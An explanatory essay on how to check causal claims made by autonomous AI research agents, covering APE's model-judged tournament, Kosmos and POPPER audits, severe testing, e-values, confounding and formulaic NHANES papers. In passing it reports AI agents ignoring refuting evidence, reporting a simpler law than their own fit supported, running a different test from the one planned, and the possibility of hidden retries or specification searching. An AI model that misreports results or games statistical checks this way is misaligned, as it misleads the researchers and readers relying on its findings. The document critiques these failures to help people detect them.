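Economists can rarely test a claim in a laboratory, so the Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE) project relies on other checks. The Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich runs the project to find out whether agents can carry out whole studies of public policies. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) describes how APE works.

The agents work without human guidance and choose both the policy to study and the method. They are limited to questions that can be answered with public data, such as government records, official statistics and surveys. A program downloads all the data through public interfaces. The agent then estimates the policy's effect with standard econometric methods and writes a complete paper. The project releases the papers with their replication materials, intermediate versions and failures, so a checker can see much more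 of the process than an ordinary journal article reveals.

A tournament then ranks the papers against research published in leading economics journals. In each match, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a lightweight Google model, reads two papers and picks the better one. It is instructed to favour new questions that challenge conventional wisdom, credible identification even when the result is null, and openness about limitations, and to penalize weak identification, failed checks and shallow analysis.

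The ranking uses TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft developed. It gives each paper an estimated quality, μ, and an uncertainty, σ, and orders the papers by a cautious score:

score = μ − 3σ

For example, a paper with μ = 25 and σ = 2 scores 19, but one with μ = 27 and σ = 5 scores 12. The second paper may be better, but it would take more matches to show that.

By April 13, 2026, the tournament had ranked 981 papers by agents and 41 by people. The human papers had an average cautious score of 27.8, compared with 12.3 for the agents' papers. APE also reports Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and these averaged 1743 and 1263. On the standard Elo scale, the expected share of matches that the higher-rated paper wins is

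1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

A 480-point difference means that a typical human paper would beat a typical agent's paper about 94 percent of the time. The human papers had already passed review at top journals, whereas the project releases even its agents' failures, so the difference does not mean the agents are worse than the average economist.

One human reader was also unimpressed. Guangming Daily's *AI当“科研搭子”，你真的放心吗？* (2026) quotes a researcher on the Chinese economy who had read nearly all of the 200-odd APE papers then public. The researcher thought that very few of the topics were worth pursuing and that most of the papers were at the level of a new graduate student. The main complaint concerned difference-in-differences, the method of the New Jersey study. Three checks were often missing or present only as a formality:

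- A parallel-trends test compares the two groups over several periods before the policy. If they were already drifting apart, the parallel-trends assumption is doubtful.
- Sensitivity analysis asks how far the estimate moves under other reasonable choices or weaker assumptions.
- Heterogeneity analysis asks whether the effect differs between places, groups or dates of adoption.

This is one unnamed reader's opinion, without a count of how many papers lacked each check. Missing checks are not always the analyst's fault. Card and Krueger could not have run a parallel-trends test on their own survey because they had only one round from before the minimum wage rose. An agent that can download years of public records can usually run the test, but readers can easily overlook that a test was perfunctory. With few earlier periods or noisy data, the test will often find no significant difference in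 trends even when a large one exists. A checker should look at how big a difference the data could have ruled out, as well as whether the test was significant.

### Looking for p-hacking in 651 papers

APE has produced enough papers that people can look for p-hacking across many of them at once. In one attempt, described in Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35*, a blogger used Claude Code to extract 651 APE papers and sent them to OpenAI for analysis. The post's title is a question about whether the agents p-hack, but the blogger mainly wanted to learn what the agents believe about how human researchers present evidence. Studying how a paper argues does not establish whether its result is false.

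The usual statistical test for selection is to check whether too many results fall just above the significance threshold. Suppose 60 of the 651 papers have a main estimate between 1.76 and 2.16 times its standard error. Without selection, about 30 of them should be above 1.96, and chance would usually keep the number between 22 and 38. Finding 45 would be a strong sign of selection.

A result of 30 would be much less informative. An agent that keeps searching until it reaches a p-value of 0.01 leaves no cluster near 0.05. The test also can't assess any single paper. APE's intermediate versions allow a more direct check, because a reader can see whether the main specification changed between drafts and whether the p-value fell each time it did.

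### What a ranking by a model judge can show

A model judge that compares two papers by reading only the papers themselves can detect that one has no robustness checks or reports a failed test. This is useful for deciding which of a thousand papers a person should read first. But the judge cannot penalize specifications that the agent tried and left out, or a misread column in the data, because neither appears in the paper.

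A ranking is also relative, so one paper would still come first even if every paper in the tournament had a false conclusion. To learn how often high-ranked claims are true, someone would have to check a sample of them by other means and compare the results with the ranks.

One of APE's criteria may favour false claims. The judge rewards papers that challenge conventional wisdom, but a claim that contradicts well-supported conventional wisdom is unlikely to be true at the outset. The instruction to reward credible null results has the opposite effect, because it gives agents less reason to search for statistically significant results. It is unclear which effect is larger.

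Zampa also tested for a possible bias towards familiar topics. He compared the abstract of each APE paper with about 1.7 million economics abstracts published since 2000 and measured how similar it was to its 100 closest matches. Agents' papers scored higher in the tournament when they resembled a lot of existing research, but human papers showed no such pattern.

Zampa favours the explanation that agents do better work on well-covered topics. The judge may instead find familiar work more convincing whatever its quality, but then the human papers should have benefited too. This argument is reasonable but not strong because, as Zampa acknowledges, 41 human papers are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The judge may also recognize papers from leading journals and favour them for that reason. Until someone separates these explanations, a high rank is weak evidence that a causal claim is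 true.

### How many claims did they try?

Readers can't calculate an error rate from a list of confirmed discoveries unless they know how many claims the team tested. Seven confirmed findings would be 70 percent of ten tested claims but only 5 percent of 140. If all 140 claims were false and each test had a 5 percent false-positive rate, chance alone would produce seven confirmations on average.

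The Kosmos paper gives an accuracy rate for individual statements but not for discoveries. Kosmos's reports contain three or four discoveries on average, so the seven runs probably produced more than 20, of which the paper presents seven. Mitchener and colleagues say that preliminary runs on the cooled-brain, heart and diabetes data gave different results depending on how people had prepared the data, but do not show those results. Separate runs may not make the same discoveries, and the wording of the objective affects which directions Kosmos pursues. Readers therefore can't tell how often a new run would produce something as good as the published examples.

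Robin's ripasudil result comes from a comparison among tested compounds, but it concerns one disease and doesn't show how often the system's proposals succeed in general. For ART, the numbers describe only how the agents narrowed the search from 200,000 enzymes to 20 reports. Calculating an error rate would require laboratory results for all 20 systems, or for a random sample of the 3,500 candidates, and the results described above concern only one.

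APE has a policy of releasing failures, so anyone can count its papers, but its tournament does not establish which of their conclusions are true.

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports its results more fully, so a reader can calculate the failure rate as well as the success rate. Claude designed proteins meant to bind to 15 chosen targets. It succeeded for 14, and 22 to 35 percent of the individual designs worked, depending on the setup. An outside company, Adaptyv, tested the designs in its automated laboratory and released the sequences and data with Anthropic. However, protein designs can be tested fairly directly, and the success rate does not apply to causal claims about disease or policy.

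The difficulty of testing explains part of the gap. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) contrast biomedicine with mathematics, where a computer can often verify a candidate solution at almost no cost. A biological experiment is slow and expensive and may answer only part of the question. They conclude that several AI findings have held up in the laboratory, but the evidence that agents can form a hypothesis, test it and use the result to improve it is "still often anecdotal".

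A team that cannot afford to test every claim can still estimate an error rate by testing a random sample. It has to list all of the agent's claims first, draw the sample before anyone picks favourites, and publish every result. Even a small sample sets a limit. If n randomly chosen claims all hold up, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 claims, that is about 14 percent. Twenty successes that the team chose itself set no such limit.

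## Making the agent state a claim that could prove false

A checker can test a research agent's causal claim only if some possible result would count against it. The philosopher of science Karl Popper used this property to separate scientific theories from metaphysical and mythological claims, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Another encyclopedia article, *Falsifiability*, explains the logic. A true statement cannot imply a false one, so if a hypothesis implies an observation that turns out false, the hypothesis is false too. If the observation turns out true, the hypothesis has passed one test but may still fail another.

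A causal claim usually implies a particular observation only when combined with other assumptions. For example, "the minimum wage increase reduced employment in New Jersey" implies a fall relative to Pennsylvania only if employment in the two states would otherwise have followed parallel trends, so anyone who dislikes the result can blame that assumption. The agent should therefore list its assumptions along with its claim before it sees the result.

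### How claims become impossible to refute

The problem is often a vague outcome. In the vitamin D demonstration, Fa and Culjak gave the second agent the hypothesis that vitamin D "is not associated with higher depressive symptom burden". The first agent had found slightly fewer symptoms in people with more vitamin D, a supposedly opposite finding that is compatible with that wording.

Verbs such as "regulates" and "modulates" cause a similar problem because they leave the direction of the effect unspecified. Suppose an agent claims that a gene regulates inflammation, and an experimenter switches the gene off. The claim would fit either a fall or a rise in inflammation, since "regulates" can mean that the gene drives inflammation or holds it back.

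An agent can also rescue a claim by finding a subgroup where it holds. Fa and Culjak's prompt allowed the second agent to keep only college-educated people, or only those examined in one half of the year. If an agent tests ten separate subgroups and there is no effect in anyone, the chance of at least one significant result is 40 percent. "It works in college-educated people" is testable, but it has to be tested on data other than the data that suggested it.

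Finally, a model can be flexible enough to fit noise. If an agent fits a linear regression with k irrelevant predictors to n observations, the share of the variation that the model appears to explain averages

k / (n − 1)

With 16 cell lines and 10 irrelevant genes, that is 10/15, or 67 percent. With 15 genes the fit is perfect whatever the data.

### Would the test have caught the error?

A claim can meet Popper's criterion and still have faced only tests it was almost certain to pass. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, therefore requires both that the data agree with the claim and that there is a high probability the claim would not have passed so well if it were false. Mayo calls that probability the severity of the test. Mayo (2006) argued that Popper could not show that a test was severe, because he limited himself to deductive logic and severity is a probability.

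The New Jersey study gives a worked example. The estimate was 2.76 workers per restaurant, with a standard error of about 1.36. For the claim that the true effect is greater than some value c, the severity is the probability of an estimate below 2.76 if the effect were exactly c:

| Claim about the effect on workers per restaurant | Severity |
|---|---|
| Greater than −1 | 99.7% |
| Greater than 0 | 98% |
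| Greater than 1 | 90% |
| Greater than 2 | 71% |
| Greater than 3 | 43% |

If the parallel trends assumption holds, these data are strong evidence that the raise did not reduce employment by one worker per restaurant, but poor evidence that it increased employment by two. The numbers are also valid only if the agent fixed the analysis in advance. If it picks the best of 20 independent specifications, a p-value below 0.05 has a severity of only 36 percent, instead of 95 percent.

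Many Bayesian statisticians reject this requirement because they hold that, once the data are in, only the probability of those data under each hypothesis matters, not what the analyst would have done with other data. That is a serious position, but even a Bayesian who sees only one specification out of 20 would have to consider how the agent chose which result to report.

The severity of a test also depends on which alternatives it can rule out. Mayo borrows an example in which someone sees one white swan and compares two hypotheses, that 90 percent of swans are white and that all swans are black. The swan refutes the second hypothesis but hardly tests the first, since the true share of white swans could be 30 percent. An agent that rejects "no effect" and treats this as support for its particular mechanism makes the same mistake as someone who treats the swan as support for the 90 percent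 hypothesis.

Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, observed a similar failure in simulated worlds with altered physical laws. In one world, drag increased with speed to the power 1.6. All five laws the agent proposed predicted new trajectories well enough to pass, but only one recovered the true law. In one run, the agent's fit gave an exponent of about 1.54, but the agent reported the familiar exponent of 1 because it was simpler. A test at high speed would have separated the two laws, because at ten times the speed, drag would be 10 times as strong under the familiar law and 40 times as strong under the true one. The study was small and unfinished.

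### Three Kosmos claims compared with random genes

The outside audit of Kosmos in radiation biology shows how to test an agent's claims against a specific alternative. Nusrat and Nusrat rebuilt the measure behind each hypothesis and repeated the calculation with thousands of randomly chosen genes. If random genes often do as well as the ones the agent chose, the agent's genes have no special explanatory value.

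| Kosmos's claim | Data | Result | Random choices that did as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of five DNA-damage genes predicts the response of the protein p53 to radiation | 4 cell lines | Correlation −0.40 | 75.6% |
| Activity of the gene OGT predicts how strongly radiation suppresses one group of genes | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% |
| Activity of the gene CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation activates another group | The same 16 lines | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% |
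| A 12-gene score predicts when prostate cancer returns after treatment | 248 patients | Concordance 0.613 | 1.7% |

The audit covered three hypotheses, one of which involved both OGT and CDO1. Nusrat and Nusrat judged the p53 hypothesis false and the 12-gene score uncertain. For the third, they judged the CDO1 result well supported but found no support for OGT.

Calling the p53 hypothesis false overstates the evidence. Four cell lines can be ordered in 24 ways, and two of those give a perfect correlation, one in each direction, so even a perfect result would have had a p-value of 2/24, or 0.083. The test could not have supported the hypothesis at the usual threshold of 0.05, so its failure to do so is only weak evidence against the hypothesis.

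The 12-gene score shows why the comparison with random gene sets matters. Its concordance, the share of patient pairs that a score puts in the right order, was higher than that of most random sets (guessing gives 0.5). Each extra point on the score went with about 2.5 times the rate of recurrence (hazard ratio 2.46). An ordinary test of that ratio gave p = 0.007, but 37 percent of random 12-gene scores had an effect at least as large. Many genes track how fast a tumour's cells divide, so "no association" is an easy hypothesis to reject. Concordance is the fairer comparison because the hazard ratio depends on how widely each score varies between patients.

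The 0.39 percent figure overstates the evidence for CDO1. It would be right if Kosmos had named the gene before looking at the data, but the audit used the same data that Kosmos had analyzed. If Kosmos had compared 100 unrelated genes, the chance that at least one did this well would be 1 − 0.9961¹⁰⁰, or 32 percent. The audit also tested only whether CDO1 predicts the response, not whether it is an upstream regulator, which is the causal claim Kosmos had proposed.

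### Rewriting the claim about CDO1

"CDO1 regulates how breast cancer cells respond to radiation" has no sign, no size and no population. A checker could ask the agent to replace it with something like this:

| Part of the claim | Rewritten version |
|---|---|
| Estimand | The average change in the activated genes' response, 24 hours after a 5-gray dose of radiation, from switching off CDO1 in basal-like breast cancer cell lines |
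| Predicted sign and size | The response falls by at least 20 percent |
| Strongest rival explanation | Basal-like cells make more CDO1 and also respond more strongly, so CDO1 only marks the cell type |
| Result that would count against it | The 95 percent interval for the fall lies entirely below 20 percent |

Kosmos had linked the activated genes to basal-like tumours, a subtype of breast cancer, so the rival explanation is a real possibility. If it is correct, switching off CDO1 should produce no change. The 20 percent figure is only an example, and a biologist should choose the smallest effect that would matter.

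The experiment also has to be precise enough to detect that the claim is false. If CDO1 has no effect and the standard error is 5 percentage points, the result will count against the claim about 98 percent of the time. With a standard error of 15 points, it will do so only about 27 percent of the time, so passing the test would be weak evidence for the claim.

Models can fill in a form like this. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked four models for research proposals with six fields: a gap in the literature, a hypothesis, the smallest test that would settle it, the measurement that would decide the test, a result that would support the hypothesis and a result that would refute it. A judge model found a difference in falsifiability in only 33 of 180 comparisons between proposals, apparently because most were falsifiable enough. When the researchers spoiled the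 refuting result in one of two proposals, the judge preferred the intact one every time. Nobody ran the proposed tests.

Getting an agent to act on a refuting result is harder than getting it to state a claim that could prove false. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, examined more than 25,000 runs, mostly in chemistry and materials science. In 68 percent of the logs, the agents ignored evidence they had gathered, and in 26 percent they revised a belief after a refutation. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is well behind current models.

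Newer models still have the problem. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) altered cell datasets so that the evidence pointed to a different answer. Claude agents, including Opus 5.5, followed the altered evidence in 61 percent of runs and kept the original answer in 30 percent. A scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict known biology, but most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. On ten tasks about genes, replacing the gene names with codes raised the share of runs that followed the evidence from 58 to 93 percent. A checker can hide the names from the agent when the analysis doesn't need them.

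A checker should also keep the original wording of the claim. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a protocol that records each hypothesis from proposal to verdict and ties every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence. Anyone reading the record can then see whether the claim's predicted sign or population changed after the result came in.

### Combining several tests with e-values

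One test rarely settles a broad claim. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, a system that runs several tests and combines their results. One agent proposes a test after reading the hypothesis and a description of the available data, but not the data themselves. A model then scores the test for relevance and discards it if the score is too low. Another agent writes the code, runs the test and returns a p-value. POPPER repeats these steps until it has enough evidence or reaches a maximum number of tests.

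Despite its name, POPPER is designed to refute the null hypothesis of no effect, not the research hypothesis. If it fails to reject the null, the research hypothesis remains unvalidated, but this may only be because there were too few data. A checker needs to state separately what would count against the claim.

P-values are awkward for this purpose. Multiplying the p-values of independent tests does not produce a valid p-value. Two results of p = 0.2 multiply to 0.04, but when there is no effect, the product is that low about 17 percent of the time. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) also explains that an analyst who keeps adding data and retesting until the p-value falls below the threshold will eventually succeed by chance.

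POPPER converts each p-value to an e-value, a measure of evidence that can be multiplied across successive tests. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) gives the standard definition of an e-value as a quantity that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. An e-value is like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null. If the null is true, the bettor cannot expect a profit, so a large payout is evidence against the null.

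One way to convert a p-value is

e = 0.5 / √p

If there is no effect, a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of 0.5/√p over that range is exactly 1. If each new e-value averages at most 1 whatever the earlier results were, their product also averages at most 1, even when the agent uses the results so far to decide whether to stop.

The 5 percent error bound follows from Markov's inequality. Let E be the final product and q the probability that E reaches 20 when there is no effect. Those cases alone contribute at least 20 × q to the average of E, and the remaining cases cannot contribute less than zero. Since the average is at most 1,

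20 × q ≤ 1, so q ≤ 1/20 = 5 percent

Suppose an agent runs three tests:

| p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | 5 |
| 0.04 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.0625 | 0.5 / 0.25 = 2 | 25 |

The product of 25 is above 20, so the agent can stop and reject the null. The last test added evidence even though its p-value was above 0.05. But a single test would need a p-value of 0.000625 to reach 20. Any p-value above 0.25 reduces the product, and a p-value of 1 halves it.

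Huang and colleagues accepted a 10 percent error rate in their experiments, which lowers the threshold to 10. They shuffled the columns of each dataset to create hypotheses with no effect, and also tested hypotheses with independent support. DiscoveryBench is a collection of published findings from six fields, and the other two collections concern genes that regulate the immune proteins interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma:

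| Percent | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 10.3 | 8.2 | 8.5 |
| False positives without the relevance check | 13.4 | 34.0 | 30.0 |
| Power | 63.8 | 58.0 | 59.1 |

The error rates are close to or below the 10 percent target. Nine biologists and statisticians did about as well as POPPER on the interleukin-2 tasks and took almost ten times as long, but each completed only two tasks. POPPER's results depended heavily on the model. The table shows results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku had a 78 percent false positive rate on interleukin-2. Both models are now old, so a checker would need to measure the error rate again for a current model.

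### What breaks the guarantee

The bound holds only if every test is strictly relevant, meaning that its null hypothesis is true whenever the main null hypothesis is. Tests of causal claims often fail this condition. To test whether the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, POPPER checked whether ZAP70's activity correlates with that of interleukin-2-related genes across tissues, and got p = 0.0088. But T cells, a type of immune cell, are a major source of both, so tissues with more T cells would show more of each even if ZAP70 had no influence on interleukin-2.

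POPPER's error rates were measured on data with shuffled columns. Shuffling removes confounded associations along with causal ones, so these rates don't show how often POPPER mistakes a confounded association for a causal one. A relevance check by a model can help, but only if the model recognizes the confounder.

The agent can also propose a relevant test and run a different one. In one false positive, POPPER planned to test whether variants near the gene RAB39A affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. Its code instead tested whether variants affect RAB39A's own activity in neutrophils, a type of immune cell. The resulting p-value was tiny but had no bearing on interleukin-2.

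Reusing data also breaks the guarantee. A p-value of 0.1 gives an e-value of only 1.58, but the e-values from ten near-copies of the same test would multiply to about 98. When there is no effect, an agent that counted one result ten times would still pass the threshold of 20 in about 14 percent of cases. Reuse can also be accidental. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) warns that model-written code may train on the data meant for validation, which makes p-values too low in a way that no later correction can fix.

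The proof requires that the agents' training be independent of the data. That is doubtful for public datasets, because a model may have learned their published results. In Zhang and Li's study, Claude models answered 83 percent of the questions correctly when given no data.

Hidden retries are the simplest way to cheat. If an agent runs five independent versions of each test and reports only the smallest p-value, the average e-value when there is no effect is 2.03 instead of 1. After three such tests the average product is 8.4, and Markov's inequality guarantees only that the error rate is below 42 percent. POPPER reruns tests when the code fails. This is harmless if the failure is unrelated to the result, but not if the agent treats an unwelcome result as a failure. In the ZAP70 example, the published total of 30.78 is correct only if a test that produced no p-value counted as p = 1. This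 rule is sensible because an agent gains nothing by abandoning a test.

### Experiments designed to break a claim

Fa and Culjak want an agent to try to refute its own findings as a standard part of its output. The agent that produced a finding would also propose other explanations and run the checks most likely to make the finding disappear if it came from confounding, selection or measurement error. Such checks used to take researchers weeks, but an agent can run them almost as easily as the original analysis, so there is less excuse for leaving them out. Journals would require a runnable analysis, and reviewers would have their own agents attack it.

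They regard POPPER as proof that this is feasible, but note that it has only reanalyzed existing databases. They want agents to design new experiments for which the rival explanations predict different results, like the one for CDO1 above. They expect the problem to be temporary, because agents with access to automated laboratories could run such experiments themselves.

The argument about cost is convincing, but an adversary who can choose any attack can break true claims as well as false ones. If an effect is real and each of ten independent attacks has 80 percent power to detect it, the effect will be significant in all ten only 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰). Fa and Culjak's own second agent showed how easily a motivated analyst can make an association disappear. A reviewer's agent should therefore also state in advance what each attack would show if the claim were true.

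The main reply is that exploratory work has value even before anyone tries to refute it. Fa and Culjak accept this if readers treat the output as hypotheses, and Nusrat and Nusrat see systems like Kosmos mainly as a source of ideas. CDO1 was not an obvious candidate, and biologists might never have examined it if Kosmos had reported it only after experimental proof.

A report that labels a hypothesis "exploratory" should also state how many hypotheses the agent considered, which data suggested this one, and what result would refute it. Readers can then decide how much the lead is worth to them. If one lead in ten is true and a reliable test costs $5,000, a drug company would pay about $50,000 in testing for each real effect, which could be worthwhile. But a legislature that acted on the same leads without testing them would be wrong nine times out of ten.

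## Checking for confounding

A causal claim can be specific, testable and statistically significant and still be wrong, because a third factor produced the association. To rule that out, a checker has to argue from how the data came about. The checker first draws a causal graph and uses it to decide which variables to adjust for and which to leave alone. This has to come before the next steps, which are to name the study design, list the assumptions that no data can confirm, and look for evidence against them.

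### Drawing the causal graph

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. Take the link between vitamin D and lower depression scores in Fa and Culjak's demonstration. Before anyone reads it as an effect of vitamin D, they should consider what else might connect the two. The arrows below are plausible illustrations, not established facts:

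| Variable | Possible arrows | Role | Adjust for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor exercise | Raises vitamin D; improves mood | Confounder | Yes |
| Inflammation | Vitamin D reduces it; less inflammation improves mood | Mediator | No |
| Visiting a clinic | Low vitamin D causes bone pain, which leads to visits; depression also leads to visits | Collider | No |

Adjusting for a variable means comparing people who have the same value of it. For example, comparing people who exercise the same amount removes the part of the association that exercise produced. A mediator, such as inflammation, carries some of the effect from cause to outcome, so adjusting for it would remove part of the benefit that the study is meant to measure.

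A collider is a variable affected by two others, and adjusting for it can create an association between them even if they are unrelated. Suppose 20 percent of people lack vitamin D, 10 percent are depressed, and the two conditions are unrelated. A clinic sees everyone who has at least one of the conditions, and only those people. Among its patients who lack vitamin D, 10 percent are depressed. Its other patients are all depressed, because they must have at least one of the conditions. In the clinic's data, a lack of vitamin D would look like strong protection against depression. An agent can make this mistake by controlling for clinic visits or by using a dataset of clinic patients.

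The back-door criterion generalizes these cases. A back-door path is a route between cause and outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the cause, such as the one from vitamin D back to exercise and on to mood. A set of controls is sufficient if the cause affects none of them and together they block every back-door path. Adjusting for a variable on a path blocks the path, unless that variable is a collider. A path through a collider is already blocked, and adjusting for the collider opens it.

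"Control for everything in the dataset" is bad advice, even though it sounds cautious. Controls also can't fix some problems, such as reverse causation. If depression keeps people indoors and lowers their vitamin D, the outcome is affecting the supposed cause. A survey that measures both only once can't distinguish this from low vitamin D causing depression.

The causal graph is a set of assumptions. The strongest are the missing arrows, because leaving out an arrow assumes that one variable has no direct effect on another. An agent can easily draw a graph that justifies the controls it already used, so it is better to get the graph before any estimates exist and to ask a specialist who has not seen the results which arrows are missing.

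### Hundreds of papers from one survey

The vitamin D data came from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests of Americans. Programming libraries can download and prepare its data automatically. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found 341 papers from the past decade that each used NHANES to link one predictor to one health condition. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, followed by 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023, and 190 in 2024 by October 9.

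Suchak and colleagues suspect that paper mills, which sell low-quality manuscripts to researchers, are using AI to produce some of these papers. The timing is consistent with this, but a count of papers doesn't show who or what wrote them.

Depression was the most studied condition, with 28 papers each reporting a significant predictor. When Suchak and colleagues corrected for 28 tests, using a stricter variant of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, only 13 of the results remained significant. The p-value for vitamin D, for example, rose from 0.032 to 0.153.

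The 13 results that survived are not causal findings either. One links poor dental health to depression, but depression could lead people to neglect their teeth, or something such as poverty could cause both. The papers typically adjusted for a standard list that included age, sex, smoking and education, but no single list can suit every question. Smoking is a confounder if the question is whether cadmium in the blood causes depression, because tobacco smoke contains cadmium. It is partly a mediator if the question is whether depression causes heart disease, because depression may lead people to smoke more.

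The papers also often gave no reason for their choice of data. Of 14 papers on one index of inflammation, ten used only some of the available survey years. Two of them studied diabetes, one with data from 2003–2018 and the other from 2017–2020, although data existed for 1999–2020.

When two papers analyze the same survey, their agreement adds little evidence that an association is causal. They share the survey's confounders, and often its participants, so the second is not a replication of the first. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* identifies 411 papers based on the NHANES survey that share a predictor and outcome with at least one other NHANES paper. The number rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled.

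### Study designs and what each one assumes

If the graph contains a back-door path that no measured variable can block, adjustment will fail and the study needs another source of comparison. Each design replaces the assumption of no hidden confounders with a different one:

| Design | Who is compared | Key assumption | What the data can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment | Treated and untreated people with the same values of the controls | No unmeasured confounder remains | Whether the groups are similar on the measured variables |
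| Instrumental variables | People whom an outside factor did or did not push towards treatment | The factor affects the outcome only through the treatment, and shares no causes with the outcome | Whether the factor changes who gets the treatment |
| Regression discontinuity | Cases just above and just below a cutoff | Nothing else that affects the outcome jumps at the cutoff | Whether background characteristics jump there |

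Difference-in-differences relies on parallel trends instead. An agent's report is usually most useful for the checks in the last column, but passing them never confirms the assumption in the column before it.

An example of an instrument comes from Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026), in *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, a set of test questions based on published studies. Does voting in one election make people more likely to vote in the next? Voters differ from non-voters in many ways, so a direct comparison is hopeless. But researchers had sent mailings to randomly chosen households before a municipal election in November 2007. In the simplest case the instrumental-variables estimate is a ratio:

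effect = (change in the outcome due to the instrument) / (change in the treatment due to the instrument)

If the mailings raised turnout by 5 percentage points in November and by 1 point in the January 2008 primary (invented figures), the estimate would be 1/5, meaning that voting in November raised the chance of voting in January by 20 percentage points. The estimate applies only to people whose November turnout depended on the mailing, so it could be wrong for committed voters. It is also fragile, because dividing by a small number magnifies any direct effect of the mailing on January turnout. If the mailing itself reminded some people to vote in January and raised turnout by half a point directly, the true effect of voting in November would be 10 points instead of 20.

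A regression discontinuity study might compare the later careers of candidates who barely won an election with those of candidates who barely lost. Near the cutoff, the result depends in large part on luck. The design fails if candidates can control which side they land on, for instance through fraud in close races. Even when the design works, its estimate applies to close races and may not hold for landslides.

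### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

A checker can rarely prove that no hidden confounder exists, but can calculate how strong one would need to be. The simplest formula applies when a hidden factor adds the same amount to everyone's outcome:

false effect = (what the factor adds to the outcome) × (how much commoner it is among the treated)

Suppose a study estimates that a job-training programme raises earnings by $3,000 a year, but doesn't account for motivation. If being highly motivated adds $4,000 a year to earnings, and 70 percent of trainees are highly motivated compared with 40 percent of the comparison group, then motivation accounts for $4,000 × 0.30 = $1,200 of the estimate, and only $1,800 would be due to training. To explain the whole estimate, high motivation would have to add $10,000 a year, or be 75 percentage points more common among trainees. If the study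 already adjusts for other variables, both the effect of motivation and the difference in how common it is have to be figures for people who are alike on those variables.

For outcomes such as disease, studies usually report a risk ratio (RR), which is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. The VanderWeele–Ding E-value gives the strength of confounding needed to explain it away:

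VanderWeele–Ding E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 1.8 this is 1.8 + √1.44 = 3.0. A hidden confounder could produce the whole association if it were three times as common among exposed people and also tripled the risk of the outcome, over and above the measured controls. The formula comes from the largest false risk ratio that a confounder can create. If a is its risk ratio with the exposure and b its risk ratio with the outcome, the limit is

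(a × b) / (a + b − 1)

If both equal 3, the result is 9/5 = 1.8. A factor that only doubles the risk of the outcome would have to be nine times as common among the exposed as among the unexposed, since 18/10 is also 1.8.

An agent can get this calculation wrong without any visible error. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains that a risk ratio below 1 has to be inverted before it goes into the formula. If the study reports an odds ratio and at least 15 percent of people have the outcome, the analyst should use the square root of the odds ratio. For a common outcome, an odds ratio of 3.24 becomes 1.8, and the formula gives 3.0. Without the square root, the formula gives 5.9, which makes the finding look much less vulnerable to confounding than it is.

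Even a correct VanderWeele–Ding E-value can't show whether a confounder strong enough to explain away the estimate exists. It depends only on the size of the estimate, so a risk ratio of 1.8 gives 3.0 whether the study adjusted for a hundred variables or none. It also doesn't cover measurement error, a badly chosen sample or searching for significant results. The checker has to compare it with a benchmark, such as the strength of the known confounders, and should repeat the calculation for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. If that end is 1.1, the E-value is only 1.4.

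VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept that researchers sometimes misuse E-values, but point out that 52 of 69 papers without them, from the same journals as papers that reported them, did not discuss unmeasured confounding. An E-value is useful for starting that discussion, as long as nobody treats it as settling the question.

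### Looking for effects that cannot exist

A negative control is a comparison in which the true effect should be zero but the suspected confounder would still operate. If the analysis finds an effect there, confounding may explain its main result too. The New Jersey restaurants that already paid $5.00 or more served a similar purpose.

*Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* gives an example from a study of COVID-19 vaccines among US veterans. A vaccine should not affect infections in the first ten days or so after the dose. If vaccinated people have fewer infections than unvaccinated people in that period, the two groups probably differ in exposure or behaviour, and the same difference would distort the estimate for later months.

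Studies of influenza vaccines have a similar problem, because healthier people may be more likely than frail people to get vaccinated. Remschmidt, Wichmann and Harder (2015), in *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, judged 19 of 23 observational studies to be at high risk of bias from such differences. A Finnish study, *Spotlight influenza*, used hospital stays for respiratory infections outside the influenza season as a negative control. The vaccine can do little to prevent these stays, so any apparent protection would reflect differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

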